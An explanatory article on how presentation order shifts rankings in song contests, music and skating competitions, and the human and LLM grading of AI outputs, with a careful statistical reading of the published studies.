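# How presentation order shifts human rankings, from song contests to the grading of AI outputs

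## Order effects, and why a random running order matters

An order effect is any change in a judgment caused by the order in which the same items are presented. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have looked for order effects in music competitions, sports judging, oral examinations and questionnaires. These effects could also affect how people and language models grade AI outputs.

Suppose a singer could perform in two versions of the same twenty-entrant song contest, opening one and closing the other, with the same song, voice, staging and jury. If the jury places her eighth when she opens and fifth when she closes, the three-place difference is an order effect. Order effects are hard to measure mostly because the contest happens only once, so nobody can observe both versions.

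An item's serial position is its place in a sequence, and the running order is the sequence in which contestants perform. Contests differ in size, so researchers often rescale serial positions before pooling data from several contests. *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion* (Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra, 2005), an economics paper on the Eurovision Song Contest, assigns the $i$-th of $n$ contestants to perform the value $(i-1)/(n-1)$. The opening act always gets 0 and the closing act 1, and the sixth of 21 acts gets 0.25. The final ranking uses the same scale, with lower numbers for better results, so fifteenth place out of 21 becomes 0.70.

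A primacy effect favors items that judges encounter early, and a recency effect favors items they encounter late. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) define the terms for questionnaires, where placing an answer at the beginning of a list (primacy) or at the end (recency) makes respondents more likely to choose it. Both effects can occur in one contest, in which case the middle of the running order fares worst. Recency can be a small gain with every later slot or a bonus for the closing act alone.

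Memory researchers also use "primacy" and "recency", but in a slightly different sense: people recall the first and last items of a list better than those in between. Haan and colleagues point out that there is no obvious reason why jurors should think more highly of the acts they remember well. A juror may, for example, remember a disastrous performance very clearly.

### When judges give their scores

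In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) distinguishes two procedures for judging a sequence. In step-by-step scoring, judges score each item before the next one appears. At New Wave, an international contest for young pop performers, for example, judges raise a numbered card as soon as an act finishes. In end-of-sequence judging, judges score or rank the items only after they have seen everything, as Eurovision juries do when they rank all the songs.

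Judges who score each act right after it performs don't have to remember much, but they must score the opening act before hearing any of the others. Judges who wait until the end can compare all the acts, but some are much fresher in their memory than others. With twenty-five songs of about three minutes each, they start ranking more than an hour after hearing the first.

The procedures are not cleanly separate, however. They set when a judge gives a score, but the judge may form an opinion earlier. Bruine de Bruin proposes that judges form their initial impressions one act at a time under either procedure. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, suggest that it may be impossible to watch a performance without evaluating it, and note that people typically adjust too little when they later revise a first impression. If so, a jury that waits until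 the end to score may still carry over distortions from those early impressions.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items together and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. The judge doesn't have to remember either item for long and doesn't need a scale. The items still have an order, because one is on the left or at the top, and a reader will usually get to one before the other. Position bias is a preference for a particular slot, such as the first or the left-hand one, regardless of what it contains. The term applies to longer lists as well as pairs.

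### Why position usually says little about cause

If the late acts in a competition keep winning, the cause could be an order effect, or it could be that the organisers put their strongest acts late. Unkelbach and Memmert cite work by Plessner (1999) on coaches who arrange their gymnastics teams by talent, with the best gymnast always last, to exploit the way judges score. The high marks at the end of the line-up then reflect the gymnasts' ability as well as any generosity in the judges. The practice would also seem to the coaches to work even if order had no effect on the judges, because the best gymnast tends to get the best mark from any slot.

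There is thinner evidence that television producers place strong performers late. Unkelbach and Memmert say only that producers "might save the best for the end". Eurovision's producers have set the running order since 2013, and EBU's *Eurovision Song Contest Semi-Finals running order confirmed by SVT* (2016) says the aim is a more exciting show in which neighbouring songs help each entry stand out. Eurovision's website also mentions pacing and variety. Neither statement mentions placing strong songs late. But the producers know the songs when they arrange them, and researchers cannot rule out that the producers' opinion of a song influenced where they put it, so they cannot safely conclude that a song's position affected its ranking.

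A little notation shows where the trouble lies. Let an entrant's score be the sum of her quality $q$, the value $s_k$ of the slot $k$ in which she performs, and some noise. Over many contests with $n$ entrants each, the average gap between closing and opening acts is then

$$\text{average gap} = (s_n - s_1) + (\bar q_n - \bar q_1),$$

where $\bar q_n$ and $\bar q_1$ stand for the average quality of the entrants in the last and the first slot. The difference in slot values is the order effect. The difference in average quality comes from whoever arranged the show. Published results contain only the sum of the two. If closing acts average 7.8 out of ten and opening acts 7.0, the gap of 0.8 could come wholly from the slot or wholly from quality. It could even hide a slot that does harm, if closing acts were better by 1.2 points and lost 0.4 for their position.

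When a lottery sets the running order, strong and weak entrants are equally likely to land in any slot, so the expected difference in quality between slots is zero. Any systematic link between position and result then needs an explanation other than the organisers' choices.

This holds only on average. In a single contest with twenty entrants the best song has an even chance of falling in the second half of the show, and if it wins from there, nobody has learned much about slots. Researchers therefore pool many contests, so that accidents of the draw can cancel out. On the rescaled measure of Haan and colleagues the prediction is simple. Without an order effect, the acts in every position should have an average final rank of 0.5. They write the relation as a straight line,

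$$\text{RANK} = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{APPEARANCE} + \varepsilon,$$

in which APPEARANCE is the rescaled position and $\varepsilon$ the noise. Judges who ignore order give $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. A negative $\beta$ means that later acts finish higher, because a low rank is a good one. Plenty of other things may influence a jury, such as sympathy for a neighbouring country. Haan and colleagues note that an analysis may leave such influences out without distorting its estimate of the order effect, since a random draw makes them unrelated to position. They do make the estimate less precise.

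Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the random playing order in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition to test whether a high score helps a pianist's later career, or whether high scorers are simply better pianists who would have succeeded anyway. They treated playing order as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the competition result but is unrelated to ability. The method works only if there is an order effect. If pianists from favourable slots go on to have better careers, talent cannot be the reason, and the score itself is the likely cause.

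A drawn order can isolate the effect of position only under two conditions, which the studies do not always meet. The first is that the assignment really was random. Haan and colleagues also analysed national finals, in which countries choose their Eurovision entry, but they cannot guarantee that every final drew its running order. They argue that contestants would probably object to any other method, which seems reasonable but is not proof. Krosnick and Alwin had the same problem in a survey experiment. Two thirds of their respondents saw a list of thirteen desirable qualities in a child, and the remaining third saw the list reversed. The group that saw the standard order was better educated, so differences between the groups' answers could partly reflect schooling. Krosnick and Alwin argue that the imbalance probably worked against the effect they were testing for, but a clean random assignment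 would have made that argument unnecessary.

The other condition is that position does not change the item itself. This is hard to guarantee with live performers. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, suggest that later contestants may watch earlier ones and try harder as a result. Haan and colleagues see little reason to expect that position changes the quality of a performance. A random draw can show that position affected the result, but not whether it changed the performance, the jury's judgment, or both. Recordings and written texts avoid this problem because their content is the same in every position.

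### Equal chances and an unbiased result

A lottery is often defended as the fair way to set a running order, and in one sense it is fair. Bruine de Bruin notes that randomisation gives every candidate an equal chance of a preferred position but cannot reduce the order effect itself.

Suppose a jury with no order effect would give singer A 7.2 and singer B 7.0, but the real jury adds half a point to whoever sings last. A coin toss decides the order. A wins 7.7 to 7.0 if she sings last, but B wins 7.5 to 7.2 if B does. The toss gives both singers the same chance of the better slot, but it also decides the winner, so the weaker singer wins half the time.

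If A and B competed many times, with a new coin toss each time, the bonus would average a quarter of a point for each of them, and A's lead of 0.2 would reappear in their average scores. A researcher with decades of results can therefore make good use of a random order, but a contestant with only one evening may still lose because of the draw. If A had been a full point better than B, the slot would have changed her margin but not the winner, so an order effect of a given size is most likely to change the winner when competitors are close in quality. An organiser who wants a particular evening's result to be right has to counter the order effect itself, for instance by having different judges see the acts in different orders.

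### How people and language models grade AI outputs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often produce text that can't be checked against an answer key. Developers and researchers therefore ask for judgments, using formats similar to those above.

In the most familiar form of AI grading, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Developers collect these choices as preference data and train a model to produce responses that people prefer. The choices can also be used to rank models publicly. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them. A visitor who cannot decide can continue the conversation or vote "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues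 chose pairs over absolute scores because a large and varied crowd is difficult to hold to one grading standard. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, and they used a statistical model to compute the leaderboard from those votes.

Someone who grades responses in pairs can face two kinds of order at once: the order of the responses within each pair, and the order of the pairs over the day. How much the order of the pairs could matter depends on the workload. Chiang and colleagues compare their Chatbot Arena data with a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which contains about 339,000 conversations from 143 people. That is almost 2,400 per person, against fewer than three on Chatbot Arena. The order of the pairs therefore has little room to affect someone who votes twice and leaves, but it could affect a worker who makes thousands of comparisons,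 much as running order could affect a judge at a very long contest.

People also rate AI outputs one at a time. A grader scores a response for accuracy or helpfulness on a fixed scale, then moves on to the next, often through a long queue. This is step-by-step scoring, except that the responses need not come from competitors in the same event.

Both kinds of work can also go to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of AI models. Chiang and colleagues mention GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judgment in benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. For a comparison, the prompt contains the question and both responses, one of which has to come first. For a single rating, the prompt may contain just one response. If each rating starts from a fresh prompt, earlier ratings can't affect it, so the order of the outputs can matter only when someone puts several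 into the same prompt or conversation. A tired grader and a language model might both favour the first response, but not necessarily for the same reason.

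## Eurovision and New Wave under a drawn running order

Eurovision drew its running order by lot until 2012, and its results since the 1950s are an unusually long record of people judging items in random order. New Wave has a shorter record but used step-by-step scoring throughout. Later acts have tended to do better in both contests, but the size of the advantage is less clear, as is whether expert judges are less prone to it than the public.

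### The first Eurovision studies

Bruine de Bruin found that Eurovision scores rose roughly linearly with serial position. Her data cover 47 years of the contest, according to Slate (2012). Marris reports in *Compete last, finish first* (2005) that juries gave all their scores at the end of the evening before 1975, and scored each song after its performance from then on. Later songs had a similar advantage in both periods, so scoring each song straight away did not remove it.

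The change of procedure was not clear-cut. According to Haan and colleagues' history of the voting rules, jurors were already marking every song from 1 to 5 in the early 1970s. They also describe a break of about five minutes after the last song, when the national juries could decide on their votes. A juror who had marked each song as it was performed could presumably have changed those marks during the break. Phone voting began in 1998, and viewers could call only after all the songs had finished, so the most recent contests had returned to something like end-of-sequence judging.

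ESC Insight (2013), a Eurovision fan site, reproduces Bruine de Bruin's estimate of the effect, a correlation of 0.23 between position and score, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.42. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) Squaring 0.23 gives about 5%, which is the share of the variation between songs' scores that goes along with position. This share can't be subtracted from a song's points, but the site misreads it as the part of the final score that running order determines. It takes 5% off the points of Loreen, the Swedish winner in 2012, and finds that she would still have won. In a field of twenty, a correlation of 0.23 puts the closing act about three quarters of a standard deviation above the opening act, or roughly four places if the scores are evenly spread.

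The copied figures are also hard to reconcile. The site reports a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur less than 0.1% of the time if order had no effect. An interval as wide as 0.04 to 0.42 would normally go with a p-value of about 0.02. The interval and p-value may come from different calculations, but the 0.23 still warrants some caution.

Press reports gave a more striking number. Dean, in *Important Eurovision research*, quotes The Telegraph's summary of the same study, in which the opening singer had a 6% chance of winning between 1957 and 2003 and the closing singer had 13%. Over 47 contests, that is about three wins for opening singers and six for closing singers. The average field in most of those years had eighteen or nineteen songs, so any slot would have a 5 or 6% chance by luck alone. The opening acts therefore won about as often as expected,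 and the claim that closing acts were "more than twice as likely to win" rests on about three extra wins.

Haan and colleagues analysed 758 entries in the 41 contests from 1957 to 1997, stopping when phone voting began. They used the rescaled position and rank described earlier, on which a negative slope means that later acts finish higher. They also allowed for the country, the type of performer and the host's advantage. A plain straight line had a slope of −0.086. When they gave the opening song a term of its own, the slope steepened to −0.124 and the opening song turned out to have a bonus of almost the same size. For a group from an average country that is not hosting, their preferred equation is

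$$\text{RANK} = 0.576 - 0.124\cdot\text{APPEARANCE} - 0.127\cdot\text{OPENING},$$

where OPENING is 1 for the first song and 0 for the rest. In a field of twenty, the equation puts the opening song at 9.5th place on average, the second song at 11.8th and the last at 9.6th. So the worst slot is the second, which has neither the opening bonus nor much of the late gain. Eurovision fans have long regarded singing second as a curse. Haan and colleagues tested for an extra penalty in that slot and found nothing they could distinguish from chance. They found no extra bonus for the closing song either, beyond what the straight line already gives it.

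The gap of 2.3 places between an early song and the last one is about as large as the host country's advantage. It is less than half the United Kingdom's advantage of about 5.5 places in those years.

The effect estimated by Haan and colleagues is also much smaller than Bruine de Bruin's correlation of 0.23 would suggest, although the two studies share most of their contests. Part of the difference may be due to method, since Bruine de Bruin correlated position with scores, while Haan and colleagues used final places and adjusted for country. The estimate by Haan and colleagues seems safer to rely on because they report its precision and the number of entries it is based on.

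### Are experts less affected than the public?

Haan and colleagues compared experts with the public using the national finals in which countries choose their Eurovision song. Juries decided 44 of these finals, with 492 entries, and phone votes decided 26, with 256 entries. Position and rank were both scaled to average 0.5, so the fitted line must pass through that midpoint and only its slope can vary. The slope was −0.246 for phone votes and −0.064 for juries, and the p-value for the difference was 0.017. In a final with eleven songs, these slopes put the closing act about 2.5 places ahead of the opening act in a phone vote and 0.6 places ahead with a jury.

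Juries often hear the songs in advance, which might explain their steadier judgment. To test this, Haan and colleagues collected 17 further finals in which the public had already seen the songs in a semi-final. The slope in those finals was −0.282, so familiarity did not seem to make the public's judgment steadier.

The researchers conclude that experts judge quality more reliably than the public, but only in the sense that order influences them less. This conclusion should be treated with caution, because the published t-values imply a standard error of about 0.045 for the juries' slope, so the estimate of −0.064 could easily be due to chance. The national finals therefore show an order effect for the public but leave open whether there was one for the juries.

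The contrast also nearly disappears among winners. In a 2003 version of the paper, Haan and colleagues report that the average position of the winning songs, on the scale from 0 to 1, was 0.641 under phone voting and 0.609 under juries. The expected average in a fair contest is 0.5, so both groups of winners sang later than expected. With 26 winners in one group and 44 in the other, the difference of 0.03 between them means very little.

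Countries also chose whether to use a jury or a phone vote. Nine of the 26 phone-vote finals were British, while Estonia and Malta together held 12 of the jury finals. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya point out that a country's choice may reflect how musically educated its broadcasters think the audience is.

Many jurors in the European contest itself were not really experts. In 1966 the EBU decided that juries should be made up of representative members of the public, although pop music experts could still take part. From 1988 it barred people with an interest in the music industry and filled the juries by age group. Haan and colleagues say that the jurors were at least carefully selected and committed to an honest contest. The study's results for 1957 to 1997 mostly show how selected members of the public behave in an official role.

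The points system causes a further problem for all the early work. Since 1975 each country has given points only to its ten favourite songs. (Under some earlier rules, each juror voted for one favourite.) If a late slot lifts a song from eighteenth to twelfth in a jury's opinion, the song still gets zero points from that jury. Adding up many countries' points helps, because a weak song usually gets points from somewhere, but the bottom of the table still contains less information than the top. Published results therefore probably understate the effect of position on weaker songs.

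### Juries and viewers on the same songs, 2009 to 2012

The EBU began publishing separate jury and viewer results in 2009, and the running order was still drawn by lot through 2012. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya used the four finals from 2009 to 2012, three with 25 songs and one with 26, for a total of 101 entries. Juries and viewers judged the same songs, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on which countries preferred juries.

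By this time, each national jury had five music industry professionals, who ranked every song after watching the second dress rehearsal. Viewers voted on the live show. Both groups judged at the end of the sequence.

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya put every rank on a scale from 0 to 100. If $R$ is a song's rank and $n$ the number of songs, the transformed rank is

$$R^{\text{trans}} = \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{n-1}\right)\cdot 100.$$

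The formula applies to both the running order and the results. The first song performed and the winning song each get 100, while the closing song and the last-placed song each get 0. In a final with 25 songs, a song that performs seventh and finishes tenth has a position of 75 and a result of 62.5. Since higher values mean an earlier performance or a better result, a negative correlation between the two means that later songs tended to do better.

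This is Haan and colleagues' scale with both variables reversed and multiplied by 100. Reversing both leaves the sign of the slope unchanged, so the slopes from the two papers are directly comparable.

The correlation was −0.140 for juries (p = 0.081) and −0.205 for viewers (p = 0.020). Both p-values are from one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya found no significant evidence that viewers were more affected than juries (one-tailed p = 0.275).

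Brooks (2023) reports these findings the wrong way round in *Making your mind up*, a blog post for British government analysts. Brooks describes limited evidence of an effect for the juries and none for the public, but the evidence is stronger for the public.

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya go a little too far when they infer that the superiority of experts found by Haan and colleagues does not extend to some major contests, because four finals can measure the difference between juries and viewers only very roughly. Working back from their test shows that the data are compatible with anything from juries being somewhat more affected to the viewers' correlation being stronger by almost 0.3. The gap of 0.18 in the national finals is well inside that range, so the four finals neither confirm nor contradict it.

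They also say that the separate results avoid the problem of the zeros, but that may be too optimistic. The EBU did not publish each juror's full ranking until 2014. If the separate jury and viewer rankings for 2009 to 2012 came from adding up each country's points, they would still include the zeros outside the top ten.

### A score after every song

New Wave gives more data. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya collected its results for the twelve years from 2005 to 2016. The contest lasts three days and has 10 to 15 judges. Each observation is one singer's result on one day, and the total of 576 works out to about sixteen singers a day.

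The slope of result on position was −0.186, with a standard error of 0.04. In a field of sixteen, the last singer of the day performs fifteen slots after the first, and so finishes about 2.8 places higher on average ($15 \times 0.186$), at about 7.1 instead of 9.9.

Even so, position accounts for only 3.5% of the variation in results (an $R^2$ of 0.035). The gap of 2.8 places is between the first and last slots, whereas two singers picked at random from sixteen are on average fewer than six slots apart, which is worth about one place. Their results differ by nearly six places on average, and almost all of that difference comes from something other than the running order. On a rough calculation, the singer in the last slot beats the one in the first about two times in three, compared with one in two in a fair contest between equally good singers.

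The opening singer cannot be compared with anyone earlier, so Antipov and Pokryshevskaya repeated the analysis without the openers. The slope shrank to −0.161, which is still about 2.4 places from one end of a sixteen-singer field to the other, so a bad first slot cannot explain the whole effect. New Wave's openers seem, if anything, to have done a little worse than the straight line predicted. At Eurovision between 1957 and 1997, the opening song did better than the line predicted, and setting it apart made the slope steeper. The change at New Wave is small compared with the uncertainty, but it does not support the idea that opening a contest is generally an advantage.

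The effect of order did not appear to weaken on the second and third days, when judges knew the singers better. The slope was −0.185 on the first day, −0.195 on the second and −0.180 on the third. The differences between days have a standard error of about 0.05, so the data are consistent with a moderate weakening, perhaps even a halving by the third day, but not with the effect disappearing.

New Wave is also better evidence about step-by-step scoring than Eurovision's 1975 rule change, because its judges held up their scores in front of an audience and couldn't revise them unnoticed after the show. Later performers still had an advantage, about as large as the one at Eurovision from 2009 to 2012, when juries and viewers waited until the end. The contests differ in too many other ways to show that the two procedures have equal effects, but neither contest supports using immediate scores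 to eliminate order effects.

The New Wave data don't show why the later singers did well. Judges may compare each singer with the previous one or change how they use the scale as the day goes on, and singers who have watched their rivals may try harder.

### How well the estimates hold up

One-tailed p-values are reasonable when a result in the other direction would be of no interest, but here an advantage for *early* contestants would have been of great interest. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya themselves say that neither of the explanations they discuss rules one out. Two-tailed tests double the p-values, to 0.16 for the Eurovision juries and 0.04 for the viewers. The viewers' result is still just below the conventional 0.05 threshold, but the juries' result is well above it. The choice makes no practical difference for New Wave, because the slope is more than four and a half standard errors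 from zero.

The table below lists the estimates with approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures as if the observations were independent. Slopes and correlations share a column because they are nearly equal when both variables are ranks on the same scale.

| Contest | Who judged | Source | Slope or correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurovision, 1957–1997 | Juries | Haan and colleagues | −0.086 | −0.15 to −0.02 |
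| National finals, 1993–2001 | Juries | Haan and colleagues | −0.064 | −0.15 to 0.03 |
| National finals, 1988–2001 | Public | Haan and colleagues | −0.246 | −0.37 to −0.13 |
| Eurovision, 2009–2012 | Juries | Antipov and Pokryshevskaya | −0.140 | −0.33 to 0.06 |
| Eurovision, 2009–2012 | Public | Antipov and Pokryshevskaya | −0.205 | −0.39 to −0.01 |
| New Wave, 2005–2016 | Judges | Antipov and Pokryshevskaya | −0.186 | −0.26 to −0.11 |
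| New Wave without 2013 | Judges | Antipov and Pokryshevskaya | −0.149 | −0.23 to −0.06 |

The intervals in the 2017 paper do not show that the order effect was present at New Wave but weaker or absent at Eurovision. New Wave's estimate is between the two Eurovision estimates from 2009 to 2012 and well inside both of their intervals. The Eurovision evidence is weaker mainly because it comes from only four finals. If the true effect at Eurovision were as large as at New Wave, four finals would give a two-tailed p-value below 0.05 only about half the time.

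In the 2013 edition of New Wave the correlation was −0.621, which Antipov and Pokryshevskaya call "suspiciously strong" but do not explain. Without that year, the correlation for the whole period falls from −0.188 to −0.149, or about 2.2 places between first and last in a field of sixteen, and the share of variation explained drops to about 2%. The main regressions, including the one with the slope of −0.186, keep 2013 in. The smaller estimate is right if something went wrong with that year's draw or data, but slightly too small if 2013 was just unusual by chance. A cautious reader might take the effect to be two to three places.

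Another concern is that results within one contest depend on each other. If one singer moves up a place, another has to move down, so sixteen ranks are not sixteen independent facts. This turns out to matter little, because a lottery makes the uncertainty easy to work out. When order has no effect, shuffling the running order of a contest with $n$ acts produces correlations that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For several contests of similar size taken together it is about

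$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum (n-1)}}.$$

For the four Eurovision finals, the sum under the root is $24+24+24+25=97$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.102. Treating the 101 entries as independent would give 0.100.

At New Wave the bigger worry is that the same singers return on all three days. The strength of the evidence then depends on how often the organisers draw the order, which Antipov and Pokryshevskaya don't specify. If they draw it afresh every day, the evidence is about as strong as it looks. If one draw serves for all three days, and the judges rank the singers much the same each time, the 576 observations contain little more information than twelve contests of sixteen singers would. In that worst case the two-tailed p-value is about 0.01 with 2013 included and 0.06 without it.

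How unusual 2013 was also depends on whether the order was drawn once or afresh each day. If it was drawn each day, 2013 is more than three standard deviations from the other years, and chance is a poor explanation. The gap falls to less than two standard deviations if a single draw covered all three days, which is not surprising for the most extreme of twelve years.

For Eurovision, Antipov and Pokryshevskaya treat every slot from 2009 to 2012 as randomly drawn. If any delegation could choose its own slot, that slot was not random, and a country confident in its song might well have picked a late one. A few such choices could matter in so small a sample. A single winning song in the last slot contributes almost −0.03 to the correlation over four finals, and removing that contribution from the viewers' correlation of −0.205 would raise the two-tailed p-value from 0.04 to about 0.07.

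Many other factors influenced the same finals. Verrier (2012), in *Evidence for the influence of the mere-exposure effect on voting*, found that between 2008 and 2011 songs did better with voters who had already seen them in a semi-final. When the running order is drawn at random, such influences add noise to estimates of the order effect without biasing them.

### Since 2013, producers set the order

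In 2013 the EBU stopped setting the full running order by draw. Finalists still drew lots for the first or second half of the show, but the producers arranged the songs within each half. Christer Björkman, the contest's producer in 2016, explained on a page published by the EBU that the old draw could put several similar songs in a row.

Fans objected that producers could now influence who won. Jon Ola Sand, who supervised the contest for the EBU, told ESC Insight that there was "no significant statistical impact of the running order on the result". That claim is consistent with the jury results from 2009 to 2012, but not with the four decades of results before them. Sand also argued that a run of ballads or fast songs probably does affect the result. If so, a song's result under the old lottery depended on the songs around it as well as on its position.

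In 2024 the EBU gave producers more freedom by adding a third option to the draw, "Producer's Choice", which lets them put a song anywhere in the final. According to Eurovision Universe's *Producers get more choice in running order*, that year's rules also opened voting as soon as the first song began. This also changes the experiment, because viewers can now vote for an early song while it is still fresh and before hearing the rest.

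The 2026 contest in Vienna followed this system. A draw in January placed each country in one half of one semi-final, as Eurovoix's *Eurovision 2026* (2026) reports, and the producers set the exact order after the countries had chosen their songs. For the final, the countries other than the host drew from 24 lots, which ESCplus (2026) lists as six for the first half, six for the second and twelve for Producer's Choice. The Austrian broadcaster ORF then arranged the songs with musical variety and technical needs in mind, and the EBU approved the order. Only Austria, as host, drew an exact slot. It drew number 25 in March and closed the show.

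A correlation between position and result therefore no longer means what it did in 2012. Actuaries Digital's *How Australia Could Have Won Eurovision* (2024) claims that favourites often get a middle-to-late slot because such slots are thought to help, and mentions that no song from the first third of the show had won since 2003. The nine winners from 2004 to 2012 came from drawn running orders. Nine winners in a row would all fall outside the first third by luck about 3% of the time, although counting from just after an early winner guarantees a run of some length. The winners since then are no evidence of an order effect if the producers were putting the likely winners late.

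The article also suggests comparing viewers with juries on the same songs, so that a song's quality cancels out. But if juries also favour late songs, the comparison shows only how much more viewers favour them.

A near-zero correlation between position and result can also hide an order effect. Robertson (2014), in *Voting Insight*, calculated this correlation for the 2014 final, the second under the new rules, as −0.014 for viewers and 0.028 for juries, where a positive number means later songs did better. Yet within each half of the show, later songs did somewhat better, with average correlations for viewers of 0.26 in the first half and 0.20 in the second. The eventual winner and both pre-contest favourites had drawn the first half, which would be enough to hide a late advantage across the whole evening. The pattern within the halves isn't clean evidence of an order effect either, since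 the producers chose the order within them.

Robertson then came closer to the ideal experiment, in which the same singer performs in two different slots, by looking at twenty songs that appeared in both a semi-final and the final. He compared the change in each song's relative position with the change in its rank among the songs that had qualified from the same semi-final. Songs that moved later tended to rise in rank. The correlations were 0.52 and 0.72 for viewers in the two groups of ten songs, and 0.27 and 0.48 for juries. Romania, which moved from late in its semi-final to early in the final, fell the most in its group with both viewers and juries. But Norway gained the most in the same group even though its position hardly changed.

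This method removes much of the difference in quality between songs, and it is worth applying to a larger sample than two groups of ten. The producers could still have influenced the result, because they settled the order of the final after the semi-finals. A song that had just made a strong impression could have received a later slot because of it, and its extra support in the final would then look like an order effect. Some movement also comes from jurors changing their minds. Of 180 jurors who voted in both a semi-final and the final, 179 changed their relative ranking of the qualifiers. One of them, Carrie Grant, raised Malta from seventh to third among the ten qualifiers within two days (ESC Insight, 2023). Malta had moved much later in the order, but the juries as a whole ranked it slightly lower than before.

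The current rules still allow a clean comparison between countries that draw the first half and countries that draw the second, since the draw is random. If researchers compare these groups over many years, leaving out the songs that producers could place anywhere, differences in quality should average out as they did under the full draw. The comparison would measure the effect of performing in the second half, including the effect of the producers' choices within it. Under the 2026 rules, each final adds only six songs to each group, so detecting an advantage of two or three places will take many contests.

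## Other judged contests, including one that favours the first entrant

A late advantage is common in other judged contests too, but it is not a general rule. Classical musicians, figure skaters and television singers have tended to do better when they performed late. But judges on a British baking show favoured the first dish they tasted, and interviewers at a Korean university hardly responded to order.

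### Classical music competitions

The twelve finalists of the Queen Elisabeth Competition, a prestigious classical music contest in Brussels, play two per night over six consecutive nights, in an order decided by lottery. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996) examined whether this order influences the final ranking. *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001) then analysed all the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999. Finalists who played later in the week ranked higher on average, as did those who played second on a given night.

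Kim and Park (2024), in *Order Bias in Sequential Presentation?*, put the gap between the opening and closing nights at about one place. In a field of twelve, that is 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the slope of 0.086 that Haan and colleagues found for Eurovision juries. The sample is small, with fewer than 300 finalists over the whole period, because each instrument has a contest only about every four years. The jury also keeps its members' individual marks private, so researchers see only the final ranking and can't follow how a juror's standards changed during the week.

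Japan's largest piano competition provides far more data. Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi's *順序は評価を歪めるのか* ("Does order distort evaluation?", 2026) covers about 390,000 entries from 2004 to 2022 and 1,067 judges in the competition's preliminary heats. A computer draws the order, and players learn their slot on the day and can't change it. Five expert judges, who know the players only by number, each give a mark out of ten after every performance. They may revise earlier marks.

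The first player scored 0.117 standard deviations lower on average than those who played eleventh or later. The penalty shrank quickly over the next two slots and had almost disappeared by the tenth. The last player had no detectable advantage. About 40% of players qualify for the next round. If scores follow a bell curve, playing first reduces a player's chance of qualifying to about 36%.

The estimated gap between the first and last singers at New Wave was about 0.6 standard deviations, or five times as large. Part of the difference may come from measuring the effect in standard deviations. Amateur pianists probably differ more in ability than singers in a television contest, and when scores are more spread out, the same order effect is smaller in standard deviations. Asakawa and colleagues did find a larger penalty in the most advanced classes. The penalty was also more than twice as large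 in heats with nine or fewer players.

Their results suggest that the upward slopes in the earlier studies could reflect a penalty on only the first few slots. A straight line fitted to a whole running order would still slope upwards in that case, as if every later slot helped a little more. At New Wave, the first slot alone can't explain the slope, but the second and third slots could still account for some of it.

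### Figure skating and *Idol*

Bruine de Bruin found that scores in the World and European figure skating championships rose with order of appearance, as they did at Eurovision. Skating judges score each performance straight away. Her 2006 follow-up used a larger dataset to answer objections to the first analysis, and later skaters again got better scores. According to Kim and Park, each competition in that study had 7 to 14 judges.

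International skating competitions have at least two rounds. A draw sets the order of the first, and in the second the skaters with the best first-round scores perform last. High scores for late skaters in the second round are therefore weak evidence of an order effect, because those skaters had already scored well in the first. But first-round order is random, and Bruine de Bruin found that skaters drawn to perform late in that round scored better in both rounds.

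The later second-round slot could explain part of this. Suppose going last instead of first raises a skater's score by half a standard deviation in either round. In the first round, that increase would move a middling skater past about a fifth of the field. She would then skate a fifth of the field later in the second round, which would add only 0.1 standard deviations to her score. A larger carry-over would need another explanation, such as judges remembering her first-round marks or the skater gaining confidence.

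Page and Page (2010) also found a late advantage in 1,522 observations from the *Idol* television series, where viewers vote by phone for amateur singers. The running order may not have been random, however. Asakawa and colleagues point out that producers of televised contests have a reason to put popular performers first or save them for the finale. The *Idol* result therefore has the same weakness as Eurovision results since 2013, and it adds little to the evidence from contests that draw the running order by lot.

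### Successive duels on *Immortal Songs 2*

The Korean television programme *Immortal Songs 2* is the contest closest to pairwise comparison. The first two singers compete, and the presenter announces the winner, who then faces the third singer. This continues until everyone has sung. *How people vote in contests* (Kim, Park and Zhao, 2021) studied 248 episodes in which the singing order was drawn at random.

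A contest like this can favour the last singer even if the audience is unbiased. Suppose there are seven equally good singers, and in each round the audience takes a new vote between the previous round's winner and the next singer. Each singer then has an even chance of winning any round they sing in. The seventh singer has to win only one round, so they win half of all contests. The opening singer has to win six in a row, which happens with probability $(1/2)^6 = 1/64$. Someone who looked only at the final winners could easily mistake this for a recency effect.

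*Immortal Songs 2* works differently, because the audience doesn't vote again on the reigning winner. After each new performance, the presenter asks people whether they liked it. The newcomer wins if she gets more "yes" votes than the reigning winner got earlier, so the reigning winner always has the highest vote so far. If the order is random and has no effect on the votes, the highest vote among the first $m+1$ singers is equally likely to belong to any of them. The newcomer should therefore win round $m$ with probability

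$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

If voters are unbiased, the third singer, for example, has a 1/3 chance of winning her first duel. Her chances of surviving the next four rounds are 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. Multiplying all five gives 1/7, and the same calculation gives 1/7 for every other singer, so the programme's rules don't favour anyone.

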